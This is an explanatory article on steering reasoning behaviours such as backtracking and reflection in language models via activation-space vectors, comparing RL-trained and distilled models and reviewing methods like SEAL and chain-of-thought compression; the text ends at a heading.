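# Steering reasoning behaviours in language models, and whether reinforcement learning adds new ones or teaches when to use old ones

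## Base models, reasoning models and directions in activation space

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. In those steps it may check a result, express uncertainty, or drop one approach and try another (backtracking). Since 2025 several groups have found that such behaviours correspond to directions in the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Adding a multiple of such a direction while the model generates text makes the behaviour more or less frequent. Some of these directions already exist in the base model, the model before any training for reasoning or chat. This finding has led to the claim that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

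The question goes back to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a companion model they trained from a base model using only reinforcement learning, with no examples of how to reason. Its answers nevertheless grew longer during training and came to include verification, reflection and the exploration of alternatives. Late in training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" often, which the team called an "aha moment".

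Their paper supports two readings of this. In the revised version, the abstract refers to the "emergent development" of advanced reasoning patterns, while the conclusion describes pre-trained models as having "substantial potential" for complex reasoning that the right training unlocks. An appendix tends to support the second reading. The base model's training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many traces of reasoning, so the model could already generate plausible candidate solutions from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

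### Two routes from base model to reasoning model

A base model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of R1-Zero, on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so given a maths problem, it may write a solution or another maths problem.

One route from here to a reasoning model is reinforcement learning with checked answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and an update to the weights makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less so. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per problem and scored each attempt against its own group:

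A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and A_i, its "advantage", sets the direction and strength of the update for every token in that attempt. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The right attempts then get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. (The actual reward also depended on whether the reasoning was inside the required tags.) The formula doesn't refer to the content of the reasoning. If the attempts that contain a "wait" and a second look succeed more often than the rest, training makes second looks more common.

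If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem has no effect on the model's update. This is one reason to expect reinforcement learning to build on what a model already does at least occasionally. It is not conclusive, because each new batch of attempts comes from the updated model. A behaviour too rare to find in the base model may have become common enough to reinforce during R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps.

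The other route is distillation. A stronger reasoning model, the teacher, writes solutions, and developers train a second model, the student, to predict the teacher's text token by token. This is the same kind of training that produced the base model, but on a much narrower range of text. DeepSeek's set held about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning samples with correct answers, drawn from a checkpoint that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. At the average length that Guo and colleagues report, one pass through the set gives the student about 4.3 billion tokens to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning provides little more than one number per attempt.

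In distillation, a student model receives a training signal at every token, including tokens it would almost never have produced itself. This is why the training route matters when asking where an ability came from. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026), the leading paper on the question, applies the claim in its title only to models trained by reinforcement learning, not to distilled ones. Their intuition is that a teacher may reason in ways foreign to the student's base model, which then has to learn them.

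### The model families

Most of the evidence comes from three families of openly available models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. In model names, "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Family | Starting model | Training for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 base models at 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B | Reinforcement learning only |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, Qwen2.5-14B and 32B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Supervised training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples only |
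| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Supervised training, then reinforcement learning |

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the cleanest case of reinforcement learning because it started directly from the base models, with no fine-tuning beforehand. Training used about 129,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. An answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The researchers removed problems that a model never solved, which by the reasoning above would have taught little. The prompt did include one hint, because it described an assistant that thinks before it answers.

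Guo and colleagues state that they trained the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with supervised fine-tuning alone, although a further stage of reinforcement learning could have improved the results. The models are easy to misclassify because their name suggests reinforcement learning and their teacher had undergone it. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can cause the same confusion. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), only the larger models in the series followed DeepSeek's multi-stage recipe, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) classes the small Qwen3-8B as distilled. Results on distilled models can show how reasoning behaviours appear inside a network, but they provide little evidence about what reinforcement learning does to one.

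Alibaba (2025) presented reinforcement learning as the core technique behind QwQ-32B, but Qwen's model card also lists supervised fine-tuning, so Venhoff and colleagues treat the model as a mixed case.

The comparison between families is unusually fair at 32B, because Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B all descend from Qwen2.5-32B. It is less fair at 1.5B, because the distilled model started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematical variant, while the Open-Reasoner-Zero model started from the general Qwen2.5-1.5B.

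### The residual stream, directions and steering

All of these models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. QwQ-32B has 64 of them. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, which in Qwen2.5-1.5B is a list of 1,536 numbers. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds the update to it:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ, vectors at earlier positions)

The running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by an output matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, so whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Later token positions can also read it.

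Much of the research on the internals of language models is based on the idea that a concept can correspond to a direction in activation space. If v is a vector of length 1 along the direction for, say, uncertainty, then the dot product h · v measures how strongly uncertainty is present in the activation h. Individual entries of h need not mean anything on their own. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue that several reasoning behaviours in distilled models work through such directions. A common way to find a direction is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation over comparison text from the average where a behaviour occurs. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns recurring patterns in activations without labelled examples.

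Steering uses the direction to change the model's behaviour. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation at a chosen layer with

h' = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The weights stay as they were. With v of length 1, the reading along the direction rises by exactly α, so a positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it. The size of α means little without the typical length of h, since a push that dwarfs the activation will probably wreck the text whatever its direction.

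Cosine similarity, u · v / (‖u‖‖v‖), is a common measure in this literature of how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Another common tool, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from inside the model directly by the output matrix to list the tokens the vector would favour if no further layers intervened.

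### Three claims about what a base model can do

The claim that a base model "knows how to reason" can mean at least three things, and people often use evidence for one to support another. The list below gives each a short name because, in practice, one can be true when another is false.

The representation claim is that the base model represents something relevant to a reasoning behaviour. To test it, a researcher runs text through the base model and looks for a direction that separates the places where the behaviour occurs, or is about to occur, from other places. The direction has to work on text that wasn't used to find it. It also has to track more than surface wording, since a direction that only detected the word "wait" would separate many cases of backtracking from the rest. The text can come from a reasoning model, so the base model can pass the test without producing any reasoning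 itself. A positive result would not be very surprising, because people who notice a mistake tend to write a correction next, and a network that predicts human text well plausibly keeps some record of whether an argument has gone wrong.

The steering claim is that a small intervention can make the base model perform the behaviour, which does not follow from the model representing it. A direction may correlate with backtracking even though the later layers do not use it, or use it for some other purpose. Venhoff and colleagues (2026) train separate vectors for steering because the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds explain variation in the activations but need not cause anything.

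The steering claim therefore needs evidence from an intervention. The base model should show more of the behaviour with the steering vector than with no vector or with random vectors of equal length. The behaviour should also be judged by the content of the output, because a model that writes "wait" and then carries on as before has not backtracked.

A single steering vector for Qwen2.5-1.5B has about a millionth as many numbers as the model has weights, so it can add little new knowledge. But if a reasoning model also decides which vector to apply at which tokens, those decisions are part of the intervention and may account for much of the resulting ability. Failures are harder to interpret than successes because, as Venhoff and colleagues concede about their weaker results on distilled models, the base model may lack the behaviour or the method may have missed the right vector.

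The sampling claim is that the base model, given enough attempts, already solves whatever the RL-trained model solves. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network. They sample many answers per problem from both models and compare pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k attempts. The main risk is that a model reaches correct answers by luck. If a problem's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses will include it about 63% of the time, so a convincing test also has to examine the reasoning behind the correct answers.

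Success at steering does not establish the sampling claim, because a model steered to backtrack may replace one wrong approach with another. Even when steering produces correct answers, it may have raised their probability from near zero. The sampling claim also does not establish that steering will work, since a base model might solve a problem once in a thousand attempts with a short, direct derivation and never backtrack.

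The claim that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to reason in certain ways depends mainly on the steering claim, and it could hold even if the sampling claim were false. Suppose a base model can carry out every operation a hard problem requires, such as checking a result or returning to an earlier step, but must choose the right operation at twenty points in the solution. If it chooses correctly 30% of the time at each point, independently, it will produce a complete solution about once in 29 billion attempts. No feasible amount of sampling would find that solution, even though the model only needs to learn when to use each operation.

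## Extracting a steering vector for each reasoning behaviour

To steer a behaviour, a researcher first has to know where it occurs and how the model's activations differ there. Before studying base models, Venhoff and colleagues developed a procedure for reasoning models that labels the text and compares average activations. The first version, in March 2025, covered 300 tasks and two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The June 2025 version covered 500 tasks in 10 categories, including riddles and probability problems, and three models of the same family. They steered only distilled models and left open whether the findings would hold for models trained by reinforcement learning.

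### Labelling the text

The models wrote out their reasoning for each task. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, then split the text into segments, mostly sentences, and gave each segment one of six labels.

| Label | What happens in the segment |
|---|---|
| Initialization | The model restates the task and gives its first thoughts |
| Deduction | It draws a conclusion from its current approach and assumptions |
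| Adding knowledge | It recalls a fact |
| Example testing | It tries out the current approach on an example |
| Uncertainty estimation | It expresses doubt |
| Backtracking | It changes its approach |

One of the published examples is a riddle about something that has cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and rivers but no water. The model first looks for an unusual kind of city, then writes "Wait" and considers something that displays cities instead. GPT-4o labelled the "Wait" sentence as backtracking. It labelled a later remark, "That might be a stretch, though", as uncertainty. The model eventually answers that the riddle describes a map.

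Venhoff and colleagues used these labels to compare reasoning models with conventional ones such as GPT-4o. The reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the conventional models, and they backtracked more often and expressed more uncertainty. This comparison can't isolate what reasoning training changed, because the distilled models did not start from GPT-4o.

Responses also stopped at 1,000 tokens, though reasoning models often write much more. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found that the 32B distilled model, when given more room, averaged 3,717 tokens on a general-knowledge test and 12,088 on problems from a mathematics competition. They also found that when a model reaches an answer but keeps writing, it follows the answer with a word such as "Wait"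 or "But" at least half the time. A limit of 1,000 tokens probably removes much of this later backtracking.

The quality of the vectors depends on the labels. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o missed some behaviours and reported others that were not there, and they recommend human validation. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a simple keyword search sorted reasoning steps into reflection, backtracking and everything else. Each pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of the steps. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which would be high if most steps belong to "everything else". The language models may also have agreed with the keyword search because they were responding to the same words.

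Comparisons with people are less favourable. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, had three people label each of 84 passages with one of eight reasoning operations, which did not include backtracking or uncertainty. At least two of the three agreed on 81 passages, and GPT-5 matched the majority label on 64, or 76% of the full set. In their later paper on base models, Venhoff and colleagues collected 400 human annotations to check their automated judges. The judges that assessed the categories of reasoning scored only about 0.45 to 0.52 overall on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. Random labelling errors of this size need not ruin an average over hundreds of segments, but if GPT-4o consistently mistakes one thing for another, the error will end up in the vector.

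### From labels to a vector

Take a segment s whose tokens run from position i to position j. At a given layer, the method averages the activations over these tokens and the token just before them:

a(s) = (h_(i−1) + h_i + … + h_j) / (j − i + 2)

The preceding token is included because the model predicts the segment's first token at that position. The activation there should therefore contain some information about what is coming.

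The vector for a behaviour c is then the difference of means over all n_c segments with that label, with m, the mean activation over all the text, as the comparison:

u_c = (1/n_c) Σ a(s) − m

Finally, the method rescales the vector to N, the mean activation norm, which is the typical length of an activation at that layer:

û_c = N · u_c / ‖u_c‖

The overall mean m includes the behaviour itself, but this makes little difference. If the behaviour takes up a fraction f of the text, m is roughly f times the average for the behaviour plus (1 − f) times the average for everything else. Subtracting m from the behaviour's average leaves (1 − f) times the difference between the two averages. This points in the same direction as the difference itself, and the rescaling removes the factor (1 − f).

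Suppose, as a small example, that activations have three entries and GPT-4o has found two backtracking segments. The first segment has two tokens, with activations (4, 5, 4) and (3, 6, 5), and the token before it has (2, 4, 6). These average to (3, 5, 5). If the second segment averages (5, 5, 7), the mean for backtracking is (4, 5, 6). With an overall mean of (2, 4, 4), the difference is

u = (4, 5, 6) − (2, 4, 4) = (2, 1, 2)

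This vector has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. If N is 6, rescaling doubles it to (4, 2, 4). Adding the rescaled vector once to an activation of (3, 3, 3) gives (7, 5, 7), and the reading along the backtracking direction rises from 5 to 11. This is a large change, because a vector of length N is about as long as the activation it modifies.

The average weights every token equally, so in a segment of 20 tokens the preceding token contributes only 1/21 of the total. The vector therefore mainly reflects activations while the model is writing the behaviour. (Later work on backtracking takes its vectors entirely from tokens before the behaviour begins.) The difference could still be explained by surface wording or by where in a response backtracking tends to occur.

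Jeong and colleagues tested both explanations for their eight operations. They computed a direction for each operation in much the same way, subtracting the mean for the rest from the mean for that operation. They then measured how well it identified the operation in new passages using AUROC, the probability that a passage with the operation scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. In Qwen3-8B, the directions reached 0.938, compared with 0.849 for a classifier given only the words and 0.718 for one given only the position. Words and position therefore explain a good deal of the separation but not all of it. The experiment does not establish whether the same is true of backtracking, which is more closely associated with a few words than most operations are.

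Venhoff and colleagues also compared their vectors with one another. Most pairs had low cosine similarity, which suggests that the behaviours correspond to separate directions. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking were an exception, with moderate positive similarity in both models compared. The researchers expected this, since a model often expresses doubt before it changes course.

### Choosing a layer

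The procedure gives a separate vector for every layer, and intervening works much better at some layers than at others. The direct way to find the best layers is activation patching, which means running the model on a text, replacing one activation, and measuring how much the output changes. Each replacement requires a new run, so testing many layers, behaviours and examples takes a lot of compute.

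Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a cheaper estimate. (Nanda is also a co-author of the steering paper.) Let M be some measure of the output, and let g be its gradient with respect to the activation h, which gives the rate at which M changes as each entry of h changes. If the model behaves approximately linearly near h, then replacing h by h_new changes the measure by

ΔM ≈ (h_new − h) · g

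Nanda compared a model's runs on two texts that differ in one detail. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every activation at once.

Venhoff and colleagues use the steering vector as the change to the activation, and a measure based on KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token. A layer scores highly if adding the vector there should change the model's predictions a lot. In the small example, with u = (2, 1, 2) and a gradient of (0.05, −0.1, 0.1), the estimated change is 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.2. If the estimate at another layer is 0.02, the first layer is the better candidate.

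On this basis they chose layer 12 for the distilled Llama-8B and layer 29 for most behaviours in the distilled Qwen-14B. They excluded the first few layers of Llama-8B, even though scores there were also high, because the vectors closely resembled token embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words before any layer has processed them. Adding such a vector would be much like inserting a word, which would change the next prediction but not through a reasoning behaviour. Qwen-14B did not show this pattern.

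Nanda warns that the estimate works reasonably well for small changes, such as the output of a single attention head, but badly for large ones, such as replacing a whole residual stream, which is where the steering vectors are added. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways the approximation can miss components that matter. These errors do limited harm when choosing a layer, because a bad estimate leads to a weaker intervention, which the steering test would reveal. But if steering fails, the cause could then be a poorly chosen layer.

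Cheng and colleagues avoided the approximation by trying their vectors at two points in every layer of three 32B models and keeping the point that worked best on validation data. For the distilled model, the best layer for influencing backtracking was 46 of 64, proportionally much deeper than layer 12 of 32 in Llama-8B, so no single depth seems to work for every model.

### The steering test

Venhoff and colleagues tested the vectors on 50 tasks not used for extraction. They added or subtracted each vector during generation, then had GPT-4o label the responses. In all three models, adding a vector generally made its behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common. This is good evidence that, in distilled models, the directions affect the behaviours and don't just correlate with them.

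In this experiment, GPT-4o both defined the behaviours and measured the outcome. If it tends to label any sentence that begins with "Wait" as backtracking, the resulting vector will make the model write "Wait" more often, and GPT-4o will then count more backtracking. The test can't distinguish this from a real change in how often the model abandons an approach.

A change in how often a behaviour appears also doesn't show that reasoning improved. One published example, for the "adding knowledge" vector, asks for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts when dealing three cards. With the vector added, the response lists facts about the deck, correctly gives the number of non-heart cards as 39, introduces the hypergeometric distribution and is still setting up the formula when the excerpt ends. With the vector subtracted, the response is brief and orderly but gives the number of non-heart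 cards as 27. A single example can't establish that steering caused the mistake, but it illustrates that steering can change the amount of a behaviour as intended without that amount indicating whether the answer is better. Separate experiments are needed to measure how steering affects accuracy and length.

### Which positions to average

Every vector so far depends on a choice of token positions, which can greatly affect how well steering works. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on 512 concepts, including moods, that varied only the token used to extract the vector. For moods, steering succeeded about 73% of the time with vectors from the marker that opens a chat turn's header, and 99% of the time with vectors from the marker that closes it. Other extraction methods, including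 difference of means, were similarly sensitive to the choice of token.

Those concepts are easy to evoke with a prompt, so the researcher knows in advance which texts contain them. Reasoning behaviours mostly arise unprompted mid-response, so the researcher has to find them. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined how well a common shortcut, keyword matching, does this. An existing method, SEAL, divides a chain of reasoning into paragraphs and labels a paragraph as reflection or a change of strategy if it contains keywords such as "wait", "verify" or "alternatively". It records the activation at each paragraph's first token. For each problem, it subtracts the average activation for ordinary paragraphs from the average for keyword paragraphs, then averages these differences across problems.

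Zhuang and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using 100 training problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. They used keywords to find 541 boundaries, or places where a behaviour seemed to begin. For each boundary, they gave the model everything it had written up to that point and let it continue ten times, for up to 128 tokens each time. A boundary's stability score is the share of continuations in which the behaviour appeared again.

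The team counted a boundary as stable if it scored at least 0.8. Only 36 boundaries did, so 93.3% were unstable. The average score was 0.167, and at 292 boundaries (54%) the behaviour did not return in any of the ten continuations.

That percentage is a coarse estimate because it comes from only ten continuations. A behaviour with a true probability of 10% will appear in none of the ten about a third of the time. An unstable boundary, one with a low score, can still mark real reflection. The model could easily have continued without reflecting, but because it samples its words at random, it can start down an unlikely path and then actually reason along it. And because keywords define the boundaries, a high score may measure how reliably certain words recur more than how reliably the behaviour does.

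Zhuang and colleagues nevertheless found that the stable boundaries made better vectors. They kept the 36 stable ones and discarded the rest, a step they call stability filtering. They also removed problem content from the vector. For this they ran only the text of each question through the model, averaged the activations, and found the four directions along which the questions varied most. If the columns of V are these four directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, the cleaned vector is

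d' = d − V(Vᵀd)

In the three-dimensional example, suppose the second entry tracks the subject of the problem, such as algebra or geometry. Then V is the direction (0, 1, 0), and removing it from (2, 1, 2) leaves (2, 0, 2). This works well only if the behaviour has little to do with the second entry. Otherwise, the cleaning also removes part of the behaviour's signal.

The team suppressed reflection by subtracting 100 times a steering vector of length 1 at layer 20 of 28, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions.

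| Vector | Accuracy with 1,024 tokens | Accuracy with 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 60.8% |
| SEAL, all keyword boundaries | 42.6% | 73.4% |
| Problem content removed | 44.2% | – |
| Only stable boundaries | 49.6% | – |
| Both changes | 50.4% | 78.4% |

Filtering accounts for most of the improvement over SEAL. Removing problem content from the filtered vector added 0.8 percentage points, or four questions out of 500. Using fewer boundaries does not alone explain the benefit of filtering, because five control vectors, each built from the same number of randomly chosen boundaries, averaged 42.5%, almost exactly SEAL's result. The 7-point gain is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the threshold of 0.8 by comparing accuracy on MATH-500, the same test set. Some of the effect of steering in all these results may also come from helping the model finish within the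 token limit, since the unsteered model's score more than triples when it has room for 4,096 tokens.

It is less clear why filtering helps than that it does. In Zhuang and colleagues' account, the activation at a boundary contains the behaviour's direction only when the model is committed to the behaviour. An average over all 541 boundaries would then contain about 17% of the full signal, and an average over the 36 stable ones about 90%, or 5.4 times as much. But averaging fewer boundaries also leaves more random noise, by a factor of about √(541/36) ≈ 3.9 if the noise is independent, so filtering would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of only about 1.4.

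The random controls are a bigger problem for this account, because they worked as well as SEAL despite combining the weak signal of the unfiltered boundaries with the extra noise of a small sample. Random noise apparently did not limit SEAL's performance. It seems more likely that stable boundaries differ systematically from the others, perhaps because they come at points where the preceding text gives a reason to check. Averaging over them would then give a different direction, not just a less noisy estimate of the same one. A classifier trained to recognise boundaries was more confident about the stable ones (0.94 on average, against 0.72 for the least stable), which fits either explanation.

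The frequency test can miss differences in accuracy between vectors. In the same experiment, at the 4,096-token limit, SEAL reduced the average number of reflection keywords per response from 39.1 to 10.3 and the improved vector reduced it to 10.7, although the two vectors' accuracy differed by five points.

The improved vector also worked in two other 1.5B models, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning and DeepScaleR, without being extracted again, and beat SEAL by 5 and 6 points. Both models were trained from the same distilled model with further reinforcement learning, so at least in this case, the direction remained usable after later training. This doesn't show whether such a direction is present in the base model.

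Cheng and colleagues studied larger models, including Olmo 3 32B and Qwen3-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning. They looked at sentences in which a model proposes an answer and then either stops or reconsiders. They computed a commitment vector by subtracting the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. They took a confidence vector from a different position. For this, they inserted a sentence asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones.

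In Qwen3-32B, subtracting the commitment vector at a single token raised the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word by 0.40, and adding it lowered that probability by 0.24. The figures for the confidence vector were 0.42 and 0.22. Difference of means therefore isn't limited to distilled models. The two vectors had similar effects on backtracking but were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 in the layers around the best intervention point. Only the confidence vector also had a large effect on the model's stated confidence.

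Under the logit lens, the confidence vector in Olmo 3 corresponded to words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, while the commitment vector corresponded to connectives such as "But" and to the tag that ends the reasoning. A vector built directly from examples of a behaviour may therefore act fairly directly on word choice, while another vector produces much the same behaviour in a different way. As Cheng and colleagues point out, even if steering along a direction produces backtracking, the model may not normally use that direction when it backtracks on its own.

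## What steering does to the length and accuracy of reasoning

Researchers who put these vectors to practical use mostly try to shorten reasoning. A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then checks it several more times, and every check takes computing time. On standard mathematics tests, researchers have used a single constant vector to cut the number of tokens by 13% to 67%, usually with little change in accuracy. Accuracy falls on harder problems, and prompting the model to be brief is a strong alternative to steering. Other methods determine when to steer during generation, and some are designed to improve answers rather than shorten them.

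### Constant steering against reflection

SEAL (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the keyword-based method that Zhuang and colleagues later refined. Chen, Zhang and colleagues first observed that, on problems of similar difficulty, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reflected and changed its approach more often in the solutions it got wrong. They concluded that excess reflection may cause errors. But the model may instead keep reflecting because it hasn't found a convincing answer.

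They built the vector from solutions to 1,000 MATH training problems, pointing it away from reflection and towards ordinary steps. During generation they added it once at every paragraph break, with a strength of 1, whether or not the model was about to check something. They used layer 20 of 28 in the distilled Qwen models and layer 55 of 64 in QwQ-32B-Preview, a forerunner of QwQ-32B.

As a simple baseline, the team lowered the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" before the model chose its next token. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

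| Model and decoding | Unchanged | Word penalty | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B, greedy | 67.0% (4,526) | 76.6% (3,340) | 78.0% (3,154) |
| Distilled Qwen-7B, greedy | 85.8% (3,389) | 87.4% (2,807) | 89.4% (2,661) |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B, sampled | 79.9% (4,021) | 80.3% (3,218) | 81.6% (2,976) |
| Distilled Qwen-7B, sampled | 89.7% (3,334) | 90.3% (2,831) | 91.3% (2,695) |
| QwQ-32B, sampled | 91.1% (3,650) | 92.1% (3,150) | 92.5% (3,160) |

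SEAL's 11-point gain in the first row shrinks to 1.7 points when the same model samples its tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which can trap a small model in a loop. Chen and colleagues note that SEAL prevents endless rechecking. Sampling alone raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 13 points. Much of SEAL's gain under greedy decoding therefore probably comes from breaking loops, which is useful but different from better reasoning.

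The word penalty also provides much of the benefit. In QwQ-32B, it came within 0.4 points of SEAL's accuracy and used slightly fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues found that models under the penalty still reflected but used other phrases, such as "let me double-check", whereas SEAL reduced these too. SEAL's vector was more clearly better on programming problems, even though it was derived from mathematics problems. With sampling, it raised the 7B model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 49.7% to 56.3%, while the penalty raised it to 53.8%.

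### Constant steering towards brevity

In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025; later version in Findings of ACL 2026), Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram built a steering vector from whole solutions instead of labelled paragraphs. For each of 50 problems, the reasoning model wrote a solution in its usual style, and GPT-4o wrote a concise one, mostly in mathematics. They ran both solutions through the reasoning model and recorded the activation at the final token of each. They then subtracted the verbose solution's activation from the concise one's and averaged the differences over all the problems. They add the resulting vector at every token the model generates.

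On MATH-500, steering reduced length by 61% in the distilled Qwen-7B, 34% in the distilled Llama-8B and 51% in QwQ-32B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the reductions were 50%, 67% and 46%. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 points in any of the six cases. A prompt called Chain of Draft, which asks for drafts of at most five words per step, sometimes reduced length almost as much. With this prompt, Qwen-7B averaged 550 tokens on GSM8K, against 536 with steering, but QwQ-32B averaged 3,400 on MATH-500, against 2,222. The comparison with SEAL is less informative, because the SEAL figures are identical to those that Chen and colleagues obtained with greedy decoding, while Azizi and colleagues used sampling.

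The 50 problems came from the same datasets used for testing, which could inflate the results. But on MATH-500, a vector from GSM8K worked nearly as well (88.8% accuracy with 1,631 tokens) as one from MATH-500 (89.0% with 1,543), so any inflation is probably small.

Azizi and colleagues also propose a formula for the strength. If steering changes the vector of token scores by Δz, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions satisfies

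KL ≤ ¼‖Δz‖²

They estimate how strongly the vector affects the scores, allow for curvature, and choose a strength that keeps this bound below 0.001. The length of Δz is then at most 2√0.001 ≈ 0.063, so the odds between any two next tokens change by at most about 9%. It would be surprising if such a small change halved the length of a solution, although it is applied at every token and the bound doesn't include the effect of earlier steered tokens on later ones.

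In a later test, *Steer2Edit* (2026) found that the formula set the strength too low for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, leaving both length and accuracy essentially unchanged. The test was not an exact replication, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the concise solutions by shortening long correct ones. Azizi and colleagues, by contrast, report that the calibrated strength for the distilled Qwen-7B was close to the point where accuracy began to fall. Steering does seem to shorten reasoning, but the formula may not transfer between models.

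### Harder problems and lost corrections

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares several ways of shortening reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B. Vitenko's own steering vector is made using two models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. At 35 points in one solution where Qwen was about to express doubt, Vitenko changed the description to predict that the solution would simply continue. The vector is the average change this made to the rebuilt activation. DEER, a method in the comparison that doesn't use steering, tries out an answer at each "Wait" and stops the reasoning if the model is confident enough.

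| Method | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: accuracy | Competitions: tokens saved | Competitions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERS | 32.2% | −3.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.6 | 11.7% | −5.6 |
| SEAL | 18.6% | −1.8 | 3.7% | −4.3 |
| Ban on doubt words at paragraph breaks | 24.8% | −2.6 | 12.6% | −6.5 |
| Ban on doubt words everywhere | 30.5% | −5.1 | – | – |
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.9 | 7.6% | −2.2 |

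Accuracy changes are in percentage points. The MATH columns cover 400 questions and the competition columns 128 problems. SEAL's strength was tuned only for MATH. Every method lost some accuracy, including SEAL, which had improved accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that Qwen3-1.7B wastes less of its reasoning on loops than the distilled models did under greedy decoding, so SEAL would have less room to improve accuracy.

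Accuracy losses grow with problem difficulty. On MATH-500, VERS didn't lower accuracy on the easiest of five levels, but lowered it by 8.2 points on the hardest. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model, still lost 5.6 points on the competition problems.

Asking for brevity was again a strong baseline. Vitenko added "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." to the prompt. On GSM8K, this cut token use by 34.9% with almost no change in accuracy, while VERS cut it by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On the 322 harder GSM8K questions, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while VERS left it about the same.

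One likely reason for the losses is that suppressing reflection removes useful corrections along with useless ones. Even the solution Vitenko used to build the vector contains a useful doubt. The model computes an area of 624, compares it with the 288 given in the problem, and concludes that its coordinates must be wrong.

To see how common such corrections are, Vitenko made the model commit to an answer before and after each episode of doubt in 1,000 solutions. The answer was right both times in 41% of episodes and changed from wrong to right in only 1.8%. But a long solution can contain many episodes. At that rate, 20 episodes per solution would produce roughly one correction for every three solutions, which is enough to matter if steering removes all the episodes.

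Reasoning also has some value after the model seems to have settled on an answer. In another test, Vitenko stopped the model once it had given the same answer at four paragraph breaks in a row. Returning that answer immediately scored 13.7 points lower than letting the model carry on as normal. Letting the model write out a final solution reduced the loss to 3.9 points, which is a better estimate of what the extra thinking contributed.

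### Too much strength

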